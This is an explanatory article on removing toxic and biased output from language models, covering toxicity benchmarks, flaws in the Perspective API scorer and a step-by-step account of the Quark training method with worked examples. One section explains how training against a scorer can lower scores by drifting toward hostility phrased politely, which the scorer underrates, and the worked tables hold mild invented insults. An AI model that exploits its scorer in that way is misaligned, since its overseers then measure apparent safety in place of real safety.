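# Detoxifying and debiasing language models by unlearning harmful outputs: Quark and related methods

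## Toxic and biased output, and what unlearning it means

Language models trained on web text sometimes produce insults, slurs and stereotypes, even when the input is harmless. Detoxification and debiasing are attempts to correct this. Much of this work changes the output of an already trained model without tracing the problem to particular documents in the training data. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) call this "unlearning" in *Quark*, though in the wider literature the word also refers to at least two other kinds of work.

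### How a model comes to produce abuse

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

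p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because of the random draw, the same prompt gives different continuations on different runs. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) conclude in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that questions about what a prompt causes must be about probability. One such question is whether a model is toxic, which means how often it produces toxic output.

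The first and largest phase of training, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the training text as probable as possible. This objective treats an insult like any other word. GPT-2, the 2019 model on which researchers tried most of the early detoxification methods, learned from about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) ran that collection through Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, and 4.3% of it, some 340,000 documents, scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. At least 40,000 documents in the collection had circulated on a single forum that Reddit later restricted.

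Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had five models continue each one 25 times. When the opening was harmless, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. The risk for a single continuation is far smaller. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) puts it at about 4.2% for the smallest GPT-2. If every harmless opening carried that risk, about two in three would produce something toxic within 25 continuations. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2, so toxic output is probably concentrated on certain openings, although the two studies differ enough to make the comparison rough. Gehman and colleagues also noticed that many of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text end with an opening quotation mark or words like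 "full of".

Models further trained to follow instructions produce much less toxic output. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On harmless prompts, they report a toxicity of 20.33% for the plain version and 2.58% for the instruction-trained one. On toxic prompts, the figures were 98.75% and 62.79%. They describe the measure as a probability in one place and an average score in another, so the percentages are more reliable for comparing the two versions than as rates of toxic output.

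### Toxicity and social bias

Under Perspective API's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. Given the opening "The report was full of", a model might continue with "errors" or with a swearword, and detoxification aims to make the swearword rare. A reader can judge whether one output is toxic without looking at any others.

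Social bias is a systematic difference in what a model generates or predicts about demographic groups, and it can exist even when no single output is offensive. *Acmite* (2026), a paper on gender bias, defines bias as an association between social attributes and model behaviour, "not merely as explicit offensive language". Suppose a model writes a short story about a scientist whose gender the prompt leaves open. Neither a man nor a woman is an objectionable choice, but the model is biased if the scientist is nearly always a man across many stories. Debiasing here aims to make the two genders equally probable, which suppressing either one would not achieve.

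Whether a model seems biased also depends on whether its output is compared with an equal split of men and women or with the actual workforce. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compared how often OLMo 3 wrote about women in 15 US occupations with the actual share of women in each. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Every stage of training after pretraining raised the odds that the model would write about a woman, and the final odds were 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. The characters were more often female than the actual workforce, except in the most heavily male occupations, but the differences between occupations persisted. The average share of women can therefore change a lot while occupational stereotypes remain, and a count of rude words would not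 detect the change or the stereotypes.

### Three meanings of "unlearning"

In its oldest sense, unlearning means removing particular training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the policy interest to about 2016 and the European "right to be forgotten", under which a person may ask a company to delete records that a model has already learned from. The company divides its training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Ideally, unlearning produces the same model as training from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, however, so it yields a distribution of possible weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when it yields the same distribution as retraining. Matching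 the retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet that condition. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fully retraining a large model is generally infeasible, and that outside auditors lack access to the data anyway.

Knowledge removal targets a subject, wherever the model learned about it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, cite an attempt to stop a model from producing Harry Potter material, whether it came from the books, blogs or news articles. Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge useful for biological or computer attacks.

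Behavioural unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops producing a kind of output, whether or not anyone identifies or removes any data. Most work on toxicity and stereotypes, including Quark, is of this kind. Bogen and colleagues doubt that "unlearning" is the right word, arguing that methods that make an output less likely have more in common with alignment, the training of models to behave as people intend. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but the usage is established, and Liu, Yao and colleagues list Quark among unlearning methods without comment. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, keeps the word and separates methods intended to remove the means of producing an output from methods intended to suppress the output, which leave those means in place.

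Unlearning knowledge and unlearning behaviour also differ in practice. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that a training objective designed for dangerous knowledge had little effect on toxicity. Their toxicity experiments also use the terms "forget set" and "retain set" more loosely than older work did. The forget set was a collection of toxic sentences and the retain set was ordinary text from WikiText, and neither had to come from the model's original training data. In behavioural unlearning, the forget set contains examples of what should change, and the retain set contains examples on which behaviour should stay the same.

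Data removal succeeds if the model matches one retrained without the data, even when retraining is too expensive to check this. Behavioural unlearning has no such definition of success, because behaviour rarely comes from a separable set of documents that could be left out of retraining. When Gadhia and colleagues searched OLMo 3's instruction data for the source of its preference for female characters, they found only 7.7% more female than male words, too few to explain the effect. Bogen and colleagues point out that even retraining without every document above some toxicity score would guarantee nothing about output, since models generalise beyond their training data. A model can, for example, form an insult from ordinary words. What counts as toxic also varies. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*,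 observe that an expression one community has reclaimed may be offensive in another. Researchers therefore choose prompts, sample outputs, and compare their scores before and after unlearning, which gives a result established only for those prompts and that scorer.

### Changing a model without losing it

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through pretraining, usually on far less text. It can reduce toxicity and damage everything else at the same time, so most methods keep a frozen copy of the original, the reference model, and limit how far the new version may drift from it. (Writers on data removal sometimes use "reference model" for the retrained model, which is a different thing.)

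The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For an original distribution p₀ and a changed distribution p over the next token y, it is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) · ln( p₀(y) / p(y) )

Take a vocabulary of three words. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2; the changed model gives 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ −0.091 − 0.046 + 0.277 = 0.14

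Two identical distributions would give 0. The third word accounts for all of the positive amount, because its probability fell to a quarter of its original value. Swapping the two distributions would change the result to about 0.09. Lu and colleagues put the original first, as here, so the penalty is large when the new model abandons a word the original used often, and it keeps growing as the new probability approaches zero. Detoxification has to abandon some words, so a KL penalty works partly against the purpose of the training, and somebody has to choose how much weight to give it.

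Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that passage. Researchers can use perplexity to test whether the changed model still predicts ordinary text well, or they can have a larger, unchanged model score the changed model's output. Lu and colleagues did the latter to check fluency.

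### Methods before 2022

Domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT, continues the original training on selected text. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) used it to adapt a model called RoBERTa to particular subject areas. Gehman and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents from a collection of about 150,000. On harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23%. Banning a list of swearwords lowered it only to 43%, and marking training documents as toxic or non-toxic, then generating with the non-toxic mark, lowered it only to 44%.

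Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene during generation. In PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), a small classifier scores the model's internal activations. Before each new token, PPLM calculates which shift in the stored activations would improve that score and applies it in 3 to 10 small steps, with a KL term to keep the text fluent. This is slow. Gehman and colleagues timed it at 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Evidence of its effect is mixed. Gehman and colleagues found it among the best methods they tried, with a toxicity probability of 17% on harmless prompts, but they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, which gives toxicity fewer chances to appear. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 and found almost no change, 51.8% against 52.0% without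 it.

GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids PPLM's repeated adjustments. It uses a second, smaller language model, trained on labelled text, to predict the next token twice, once as if the text were wanted and once as if it were unwanted. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to convert these predictions into the probability, for every candidate token at once, that the text would be the wanted kind. It then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by a power of that number. GeDi took 0.095 seconds to generate each token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM.

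DExperts combines three models in one line. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned an "expert" on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half had. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and then rescales the results. With α = 2, the value used in the main experiments, a token keeps a quarter of its weight before rescaling if the anti-expert gives it twice the probability the expert does. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to about 13%, and an expert and anti-expert trained on only about 650 comments did about as well as GeDi. The extra models have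 to run for every token, which slows generation. Surana and colleagues, repeating the experiment in 2026, measured 2.0 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone.

Steering of this kind leaves the original model as toxic as before once the steering is off. DAPT does change the model, but it trains only on clean text and makes no use of the model's own bad outputs. A more direct approach would be to fine-tune the model on a detector's scores, but standard fine-tuning can't use them directly. It adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the training objective, which requires an unbroken chain of derivatives from the objective back to the weights. A detector such as Perspective API gives one score to a finished passage. The model generates that passage by randomly drawing discrete tokens, which breaks the chain. A bad score for a twenty-token sentence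 also doesn't identify the token responsible. Reinforcement learning can train a model on scores for whole outputs, but the versions available in 2022 relied on additional models and special adjustments to keep training stable. Lu and colleagues designed Quark to learn from the same scores using little more than ordinary language-model training.

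## Measuring toxicity before and after

Researchers evaluate Quark and most competing methods with the same procedure, which comes from the 2020 study RealToxicityPrompts. The procedure reduces thousands of model outputs to two numbers. Both depend on Perspective API, the toxicity detector that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will shut down at the end of 2026.

### Prompts, continuations and two numbers

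Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from sentences in an open copy of GPT-2's training data. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt. Perspective rated 21,744 of the prompts as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic, and researchers usually report results for the two groups separately.

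The model continues every prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores each continuation without the prompt. Researchers then calculate:

- the average maximum toxicity, which is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts;
- the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% and an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 on harmless prompts, compared with 88% and 0.75 on toxic prompts.

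Both numbers describe the worst of 25 outputs, so they would rise if the model produced more. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. A worst-case measure suits a system with many users, since somebody will eventually see the worst output, but it's a poor guide to how often any one user will see it.

The prompts are also fragments of English web pages, which are not what people usually type into a chatbot. Dan and colleagues list several successors, among them RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, and TET, which has 2,546 prompts taken from one million real conversations with language models. Social bias needs separate tests, such as StereoSet.

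### How 25 attempts magnify a rare event

Suppose that every continuation of every prompt has the same chance q of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are clean is (1 − q)²⁵, so

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵

Lu and colleagues report that the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 falls from 0.520 for the original GPT-2 to 0.035 after Quark. If each continuation independently has the same probability q of being toxic, then q is 1 − 0.480^(1/25), or about 2.9%, for the original model. A model can therefore produce something toxic for more than half of all prompts even though about 97 of every 100 continuations are clean. For Quark, q is about 0.14%, or one continuation in 700.

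Real prompts differ in risk. If half of them have a 0.5% chance of a toxic continuation and the other half a 9.7% chance, the toxicity probability is again 52%, but the average rate is 5.1%. A prompt counts once whether it yields one toxic continuation or ten, so the extra ones from risky prompts aren't counted. (The curve 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ is concave, so Jensen's inequality applies.) Assuming identical prompts therefore gives the lowest average rate that fits the result. The actual average rate was at least 2.9% before and at least 0.14% after.

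The highest possible average rate equals the toxicity probability, which would require every affected prompt to produce only toxic text. The average rate is therefore between 2.9% and 52% for the original model and between 0.14% and 3.5% for the Quark model. These ranges overlap slightly, so the two toxicity probabilities alone don't prove that the average rate fell, although the risk would have to follow a very odd pattern for it not to have fallen. They also don't show by what factor it fell.

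The simple remedy is to report the share of all continuations that are toxic. HELM, a public benchmark of language models from Stanford University, uses this "toxic fraction" as its main toxicity measure. HELM also reports a toxicity probability, computed over five continuations per prompt. A model with a 2.9% chance of producing a toxic continuation on every prompt would score 14% on that version and 52% on the original, so papers need to report the number of continuations with the result.

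"Maximum" can also mean different things. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, report the highest score in the entire test set, which one bad output in thousands is enough to keep high. Their method cut the share of toxic outputs from Llama 3.1 8B from 39.5% to 20.0%, but lowered the maximum only from 96.8% to 90.6%.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It was free and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and argues that it was never fit for such a central role.

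They object in part to Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away. The people who labelled the training comments could mark a comment as toxic if either condition held, so the labels are broader than the definition. It's also unclear how reliably toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

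A Perspective score is the likelihood that a reader will perceive a comment as toxic, according to Jigsaw documentation quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, rejected Perspective for this reason. Average maximum toxicity can likewise fall without the outputs becoming less severe.

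Researchers disagree about whether the likelihood can be taken literally. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated the model, meaning that it adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because half the texts in Jigsaw's reference dataset were toxic, unlike in any real collection of text. Suppose that nine out of ten texts with a score of 0.9 in that dataset are toxic. In a collection where only one text in 100 is toxic, Bayes' rule divides those 9-to-1 odds by 99, giving odds of 1 to 11. Only about 8% of texts with that score would then be toxic, assuming that toxic and clean texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset. Successful detoxification makes toxic output rarer, so a larger share of the texts the scorer still flags will be false alarms.

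In the standard procedure, Perspective also scores a continuation without taking the prompt into account. The words "don't deserve a vote" therefore get the same score after "Ten-year-olds", where they express an ordinary opinion, as after the name of an ethnic group, where they are hostile. Only the first 501 characters of a text count towards the score. That makes no difference to a 20-token continuation, but a long chatbot answer could turn abusive after that point without affecting its score.

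Some of Perspective's errors are systematic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which it wrongly flagged African-American English, reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hate, and missed hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

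Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 outputs from GPT-2. The samples are small, but they suggest that the scorer was less reliable on machine-written text, which is what detoxification studies use it to grade.

### The same text, different scores

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, without version numbers and often without notice. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with the service for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 in the other direction.

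Many of the changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for the start of a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, while scores for several prompts with compound swearwords rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.8 or 0.9. The newer model was probably better, but problems arose when researchers compared its scores with old ones.

This had happened by accident in HELM, because it added models over several months and kept existing scores. When HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same text.

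Research on detoxification had the same problem. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method from late 2022, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its published outputs. The paper that introduced UDDIA had copied its baseline results from the 2021 DExperts paper. Rescoring usually lowered toxicity scores, so a new method could look better than an old one just because it was scored later. When all the methods were rescored, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had on publication, and DAPT looked better.

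A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem if the researchers score both models' outputs at the same time. They also need to rescore the prompts, because otherwise the "toxic" group still contains the football club prompt and thousands of other harmless ones, which makes models look safer on toxic prompts than they are.

### One scorer in several roles

A toxicity scorer can be used to select training text, provide the reward and evaluate the result. In the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Some studies used it in more than one role. Lu and colleagues, for example, used Perspective both as Quark's reward and for its main toxicity results. Hartmann and colleagues also cite DExperts, but the overlap there is looser because Liu, Sap and colleagues trained it on human-labelled comments from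 a competition run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, and then evaluated it with Perspective.

The problem is easier to see if the score of a text x has two parts:

s(x) = t(x) + e(x)

Here t(x) is how toxic readers would find the text and e(x) is the scorer's error. Training can lower s by lowering t, which is the aim. It can also lower s by moving the model towards text whose toxicity the scorer underrates, such as hostility in polite words, or away from text whose toxicity it overrates, such as any mention of gay people. If the researchers grade the model with s, all three changes count as success.

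Filtering has a similar effect. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of African-American English, filtering removes too much of that dialect from the training text. The model may then handle the dialect badly, but Perspective scores can't show the loss, because Perspective rates the missing text as toxic.

A result from the same scorer still shows that the training objective carried over to prompts the model had not seen, which is not guaranteed. It can't show how much of the fall in s came from t. Hartmann and colleagues don't measure this either, and they acknowledge that their argument about a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their review of the literature.

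They also concede that Perspective's failures are unusually visible because Jigsaw was unusually open. Jigsaw published model documentation, training data and its own bias tests, while nothing comparable exists for closed competitors. The amount of criticism is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than those competitors. In one real-world evaluation of hate speech detection, Perspective performed poorly but better than the academic models.

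### What can replace Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones on the same scale.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must retrieve from the original datasets. It provides a fixed baseline for old benchmarks but can't be used to score new models' outputs. The scores also can't be matched to a version of Perspective's model, because Perspective never disclosed which one was running. Each score is labeled only with the time of its query, between May and August 2026.

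Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Researchers can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, which avoids silent retraining. However, its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares Perspective's definition of toxicity and probably many of its errors. It is therefore a weak check on a model whose reward came from Perspective. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Its developers also warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

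Open-weight guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. They accept a written policy as part of the input, so researchers can define toxicity themselves, but the result then depends on the policy's wording.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. The guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content in categories outside their documented coverage. Guard models' confidence is also unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for ten guards. The gap was 9.5 percentage points for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for the newer Llama Guard 4, and 25.8 for the smallest Granite Guardian.

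A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. Hu found that such models make very different kinds of error. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. These are small models from 2024, but the newer gpt-5.4-mini still missed 19%. Such errors can hide an improvement. If r is the true rate of toxic output, m the share of toxic outputs that the judge misses and f the share of clean ones that it flags, then

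measured rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Suppose unlearning cuts the true rate from 20% to 2%. With Llama's error rates, the measured rate would fall from 86% to 85%. With OLMo's, it would fall from 17% to 11%. Neither judge would show the tenfold improvement. Error rates on ordinary toxic sentences may be lower than on Hu's mix of benchmarks, but researchers have to measure them to find out.

Recent language models match human toxicity ratings much more closely than Perspective and Detoxify do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate 521 sentences for toxicity on several scales and compared the results with ratings from 15 people per sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average ratings were off by 0.16 points, while Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03 points too low. Part of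 this gap may come from the difference in units, since both classifiers produce a likelihood and the human raters used a seven-point scale. All the sentences came from a single model, Grok 4.1.

The judges were sensitive to how Vaugrante and Hagendorff set them up. Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, and a scale from −3 to 3 made judges overestimate toxicity. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth in two others. Averaging three judges from different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%.

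Researchers check all of these tools against human ratings, but people also disagree about toxicity. Agreement among Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters was 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.86 when people rated whether sentences were positive or negative. Pozzobon and colleagues note that human rating is expensive and that reading a great deal of abuse can cause lasting psychological harm. The amount of text is another obstacle, since the non-toxic half of the standard procedure alone produces 1.9 million continuations.

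### A protocol for new studies

These weaknesses suggest a way to run a before-and-after comparison without Perspective:

1. Choose a scorer that played no part in filtering the data or supplying the reward, and whose developers trained it on different labels. If the reward came from Perspective or Detoxify, a guard model or a panel of language-model judges is a better choice than the other Jigsaw-based classifier.
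2. Use open weights and keep a copy. Record the exact version, the judge's instructions, the rating scale, the threshold and the date.
3. Run both models on the same prompts with the same sampling settings, score all outputs together, and publish them so that others can rescore them later.
4. Report the toxic fraction along with the two standard measures, and give the number of continuations per prompt.
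5. Ask several people to rate a sample of outputs without telling them which model wrote which. At a toxic rate of 0.14%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two toxic outputs, so draw separate samples from the outputs that the scorer flagged and those it passed. Weighted by the size of each group, the ratings give estimates of m and f, and the true rate is then (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f). Estimate m and f separately for each model, because unlearning changes the kind of text that the scorer has to judge.

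## How Quark works, step by step

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, samples text from a language model, scores it and labels each sample by the rank of its score. It then trains the model to produce text whose rank matches the label placed before the prompt. After training, the operator always places the top-rank label there. Lu and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022 and applied it to toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition, mainly by changing the scorer.

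### The training loop

An implementation starts from a pretrained model p₀, a set of prompts and a scorer that gives each finished output a reward. For toxicity, the reward runs from 0 for toxic text to 1 for clean text. The programmer keeps p₀ as the frozen reference model and makes a copy, p, to train. The copy gets K additional tokens, r₁ to r_K, in its vocabulary. Each of these reward tokens has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and at first these embeddings carry no information about reward. Training then goes as follows:

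1. Start the data pool. Have the original model continue every prompt, score the outputs, and store each prompt with its output and reward. Existing text can also fill the pool.
2. Sort the whole pool from the lowest reward to the highest and cut it into K quantiles of equal size. Examples in the lowest quantile get r₁ and those in the highest get r_K.
3. Train for a fixed number of steps. For each training example, pick a quantile at random, draw a stored output from it, put its reward token in front of the prompt, and adjust the weights to improve the objective given below.
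4. Put r_K in front of every prompt, have the current model continue it, score the new outputs and add them to the pool.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after the last planned round of training.

To generate text with the finished model, put r_K in front of the user's prompt.

The pseudocode from Lu and colleagues puts step 4 at the start of each round. Followed literally, that order uses r_K before training has given the token any meaning, so the order above is safer. Lu and colleagues have also released their code and trained models. The toxicity code calls Perspective API, so rerunning the training after 2026 will require another scorer.

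Quark doesn't need a usable derivative of the detector's scores because it uses them only to sort outputs. By the time training starts, the outputs are fixed text, and the model learns them as it would any other text. Every word of an insult goes into training under the same reward token, so Quark doesn't have to find the word that earned the bad score. The model learns the difference from word frequencies, since "idiot" follows r₁ far more often than r_K, while "the" follows both about equally.

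Bayes' rule explains why the loop has to repeat. If the model learned the first pool perfectly, its distribution after the top token would be

p(y | r_K, x) = p₀(y | x) · P(top quantile | x, y) / P(top quantile | x)

where x is the prompt and y the output. The reward determines whether an output belongs to the top quantile, so the middle factor is either 1 or 0. The result is the original model restricted to its own best outputs, which an operator could also get by sampling many times and discarding the rest. Step 4 draws new samples from this restricted model, and the next sorting selects the best of those, so the restriction tightens from round to round.

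### The objective

Let hₜ stand for the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the output. Training maximises

E[ log p(y | rₖ, x) − β · Σₜ KL( p₀(· | hₜ) ‖ p(· | rₖ, hₜ) ) ]

E denotes an average over training examples. The program draws k uniformly from 1 to K and then draws a prompt and output from quantile k.

The conditional likelihood term, log p(y | rₖ, x), is the log-probability of the stored output y given its reward token rₖ and prompt x. It is the ordinary pretraining objective with one extra input token, computed only over the output tokens. It applies to all quantiles, so training makes clean outputs more probable after r_K and toxic outputs more probable after r₁.

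The other term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model. At every position in the output, it compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. The reference model receives the same text without the reward token. The weight β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the likelihood term; Lu and colleagues used 0.05 for toxicity.

Quark's divergence puts the original distribution first, so it penalises dropping a word that the original model used more than taking up a new one. If the new model lowers a word's probability from 10% to 0.1% and the remaining words keep their proportions, the divergence is 0.37. If it instead raises a word from 0.1% to 10%, the divergence is only 0.10. Putting the new model first would swap the two numbers. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert calls Quark's direction "mass-covering", since the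 new model has to cover everything the original might produce. The opposite direction, which is usual in reinforcement learning, penalises the new model only where the new model itself places probability.

The objective also implies a limit on how far Quark can suppress a word. Let qₖ(w) be the share of cases in quantile k in which word w comes next after a given text. The parts of the objective that depend on the new model add up to

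Σ_w [ qₖ(w) + β · p₀(w) ] · log p(w)

and this sum is largest when

p(w) = ( qₖ(w) + β · p₀(w) ) / (1 + β)

The best possible model is therefore a mixture of the quantile's text and the original model. With β = 0.05, the original makes up 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, of the mixture. If a swearword had a probability of 10% in the original model and never occurs in the top quantile, its probability would fall to 0.48%. In practice, training only approximates this optimum, because the model uses the same weights for all contexts and training stops after a fixed number of steps.

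The direction of the penalty is easy to get wrong in code. PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, has a KL function that takes the trained model's log-probabilities first and the target's second, according to its *KLDivLoss* page. The sample code in the appendix by Lu and colleagues passes the original model first, which computes the opposite direction from their formula. The difference is large. For the same swearword, the opposite direction would multiply the original probability by roughly e^(−1/β), which leaves a few billionths of it at β = 0.05.

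The sample also keeps the function's default setting, which averages over the whole vocabulary. According to PyTorch's warning, this does not return the true KL divergence. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the result would be about 50,000 times too small. Lu and colleagues write that they used a batched version of the sample in practice, so it is unclear exactly what penalty their experiments applied.

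To match the formula, the program must pass the new model's log-probabilities first and the original's second, set `log_target=True`, exclude the prompt and any padding, and use the "batchmean" setting. It must also sum the likelihood over the output's tokens, because averaging would change the meaning of β. In a GPT-2-style model, the reward token shifts the new model's predictions one position to the right, so the program has to realign them with the original's.

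### One round by hand

Take K = 3, three prompts and two outputs for each prompt. The outputs and rewards here are invented. After sorting, the six examples give these training inputs:

| Reward | Reward token | Prompt | Output to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | r₁ | My neighbour is | an idiot |
| 0.25 | r₁ | The report was full of | crap |
| 0.35 | r₂ | The film was | bloody awful |
| 0.80 | r₂ | The film was | rather dull |
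| 0.90 | r₃ | The report was full of | errors |
| 0.96 | r₃ | My neighbour is | a retired nurse |

Quark sorts the whole pool together rather than prompt by prompt, so the film prompt has no example in the top group. The model has to generalize from the other prompts to what r₃ means for films. "Bloody awful" and "rather dull" get the same token despite very different rewards, because Quark uses only the order of the rewards.

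In the first row, if the model gives "an" a probability of 0.2 and then "idiot" 0.01 before training, the likelihood term is ln 0.2 + ln 0.01 ≈ −6.2. If training raises these probabilities after r₁ to 0.25 and 0.2, the term rises to −3.0. Assuming the other words keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.01 at the first position and 0.18 at the second, and multiplying the sum by β gives a penalty of about 0.01. The likelihood term therefore improves by 3.2 with almost no penalty, because the model has become more likely to write "an idiot" after r₁.

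Now the model continues each prompt once with r₃ in front. Suppose it produces "useful figures" (0.97), "a keen gardener" (0.95) and "worth seeing" (0.93). The pool grows to nine examples, and each group to three:

| Reward | Output | Old token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | an idiot | r₁ | r₁ |
| 0.25 | crap | r₁ | r₁ |
| 0.35 | bloody awful | r₂ | r₁ |
| 0.80 | rather dull | r₂ | r₂ |
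| 0.90 | errors | r₃ | r₂ |
| 0.93 | worth seeing | new | r₂ |
| 0.95 | a keen gardener | new | r₃ |
| 0.96 | a retired nurse | r₃ | r₃ |
| 0.97 | useful figures | new | r₃ |

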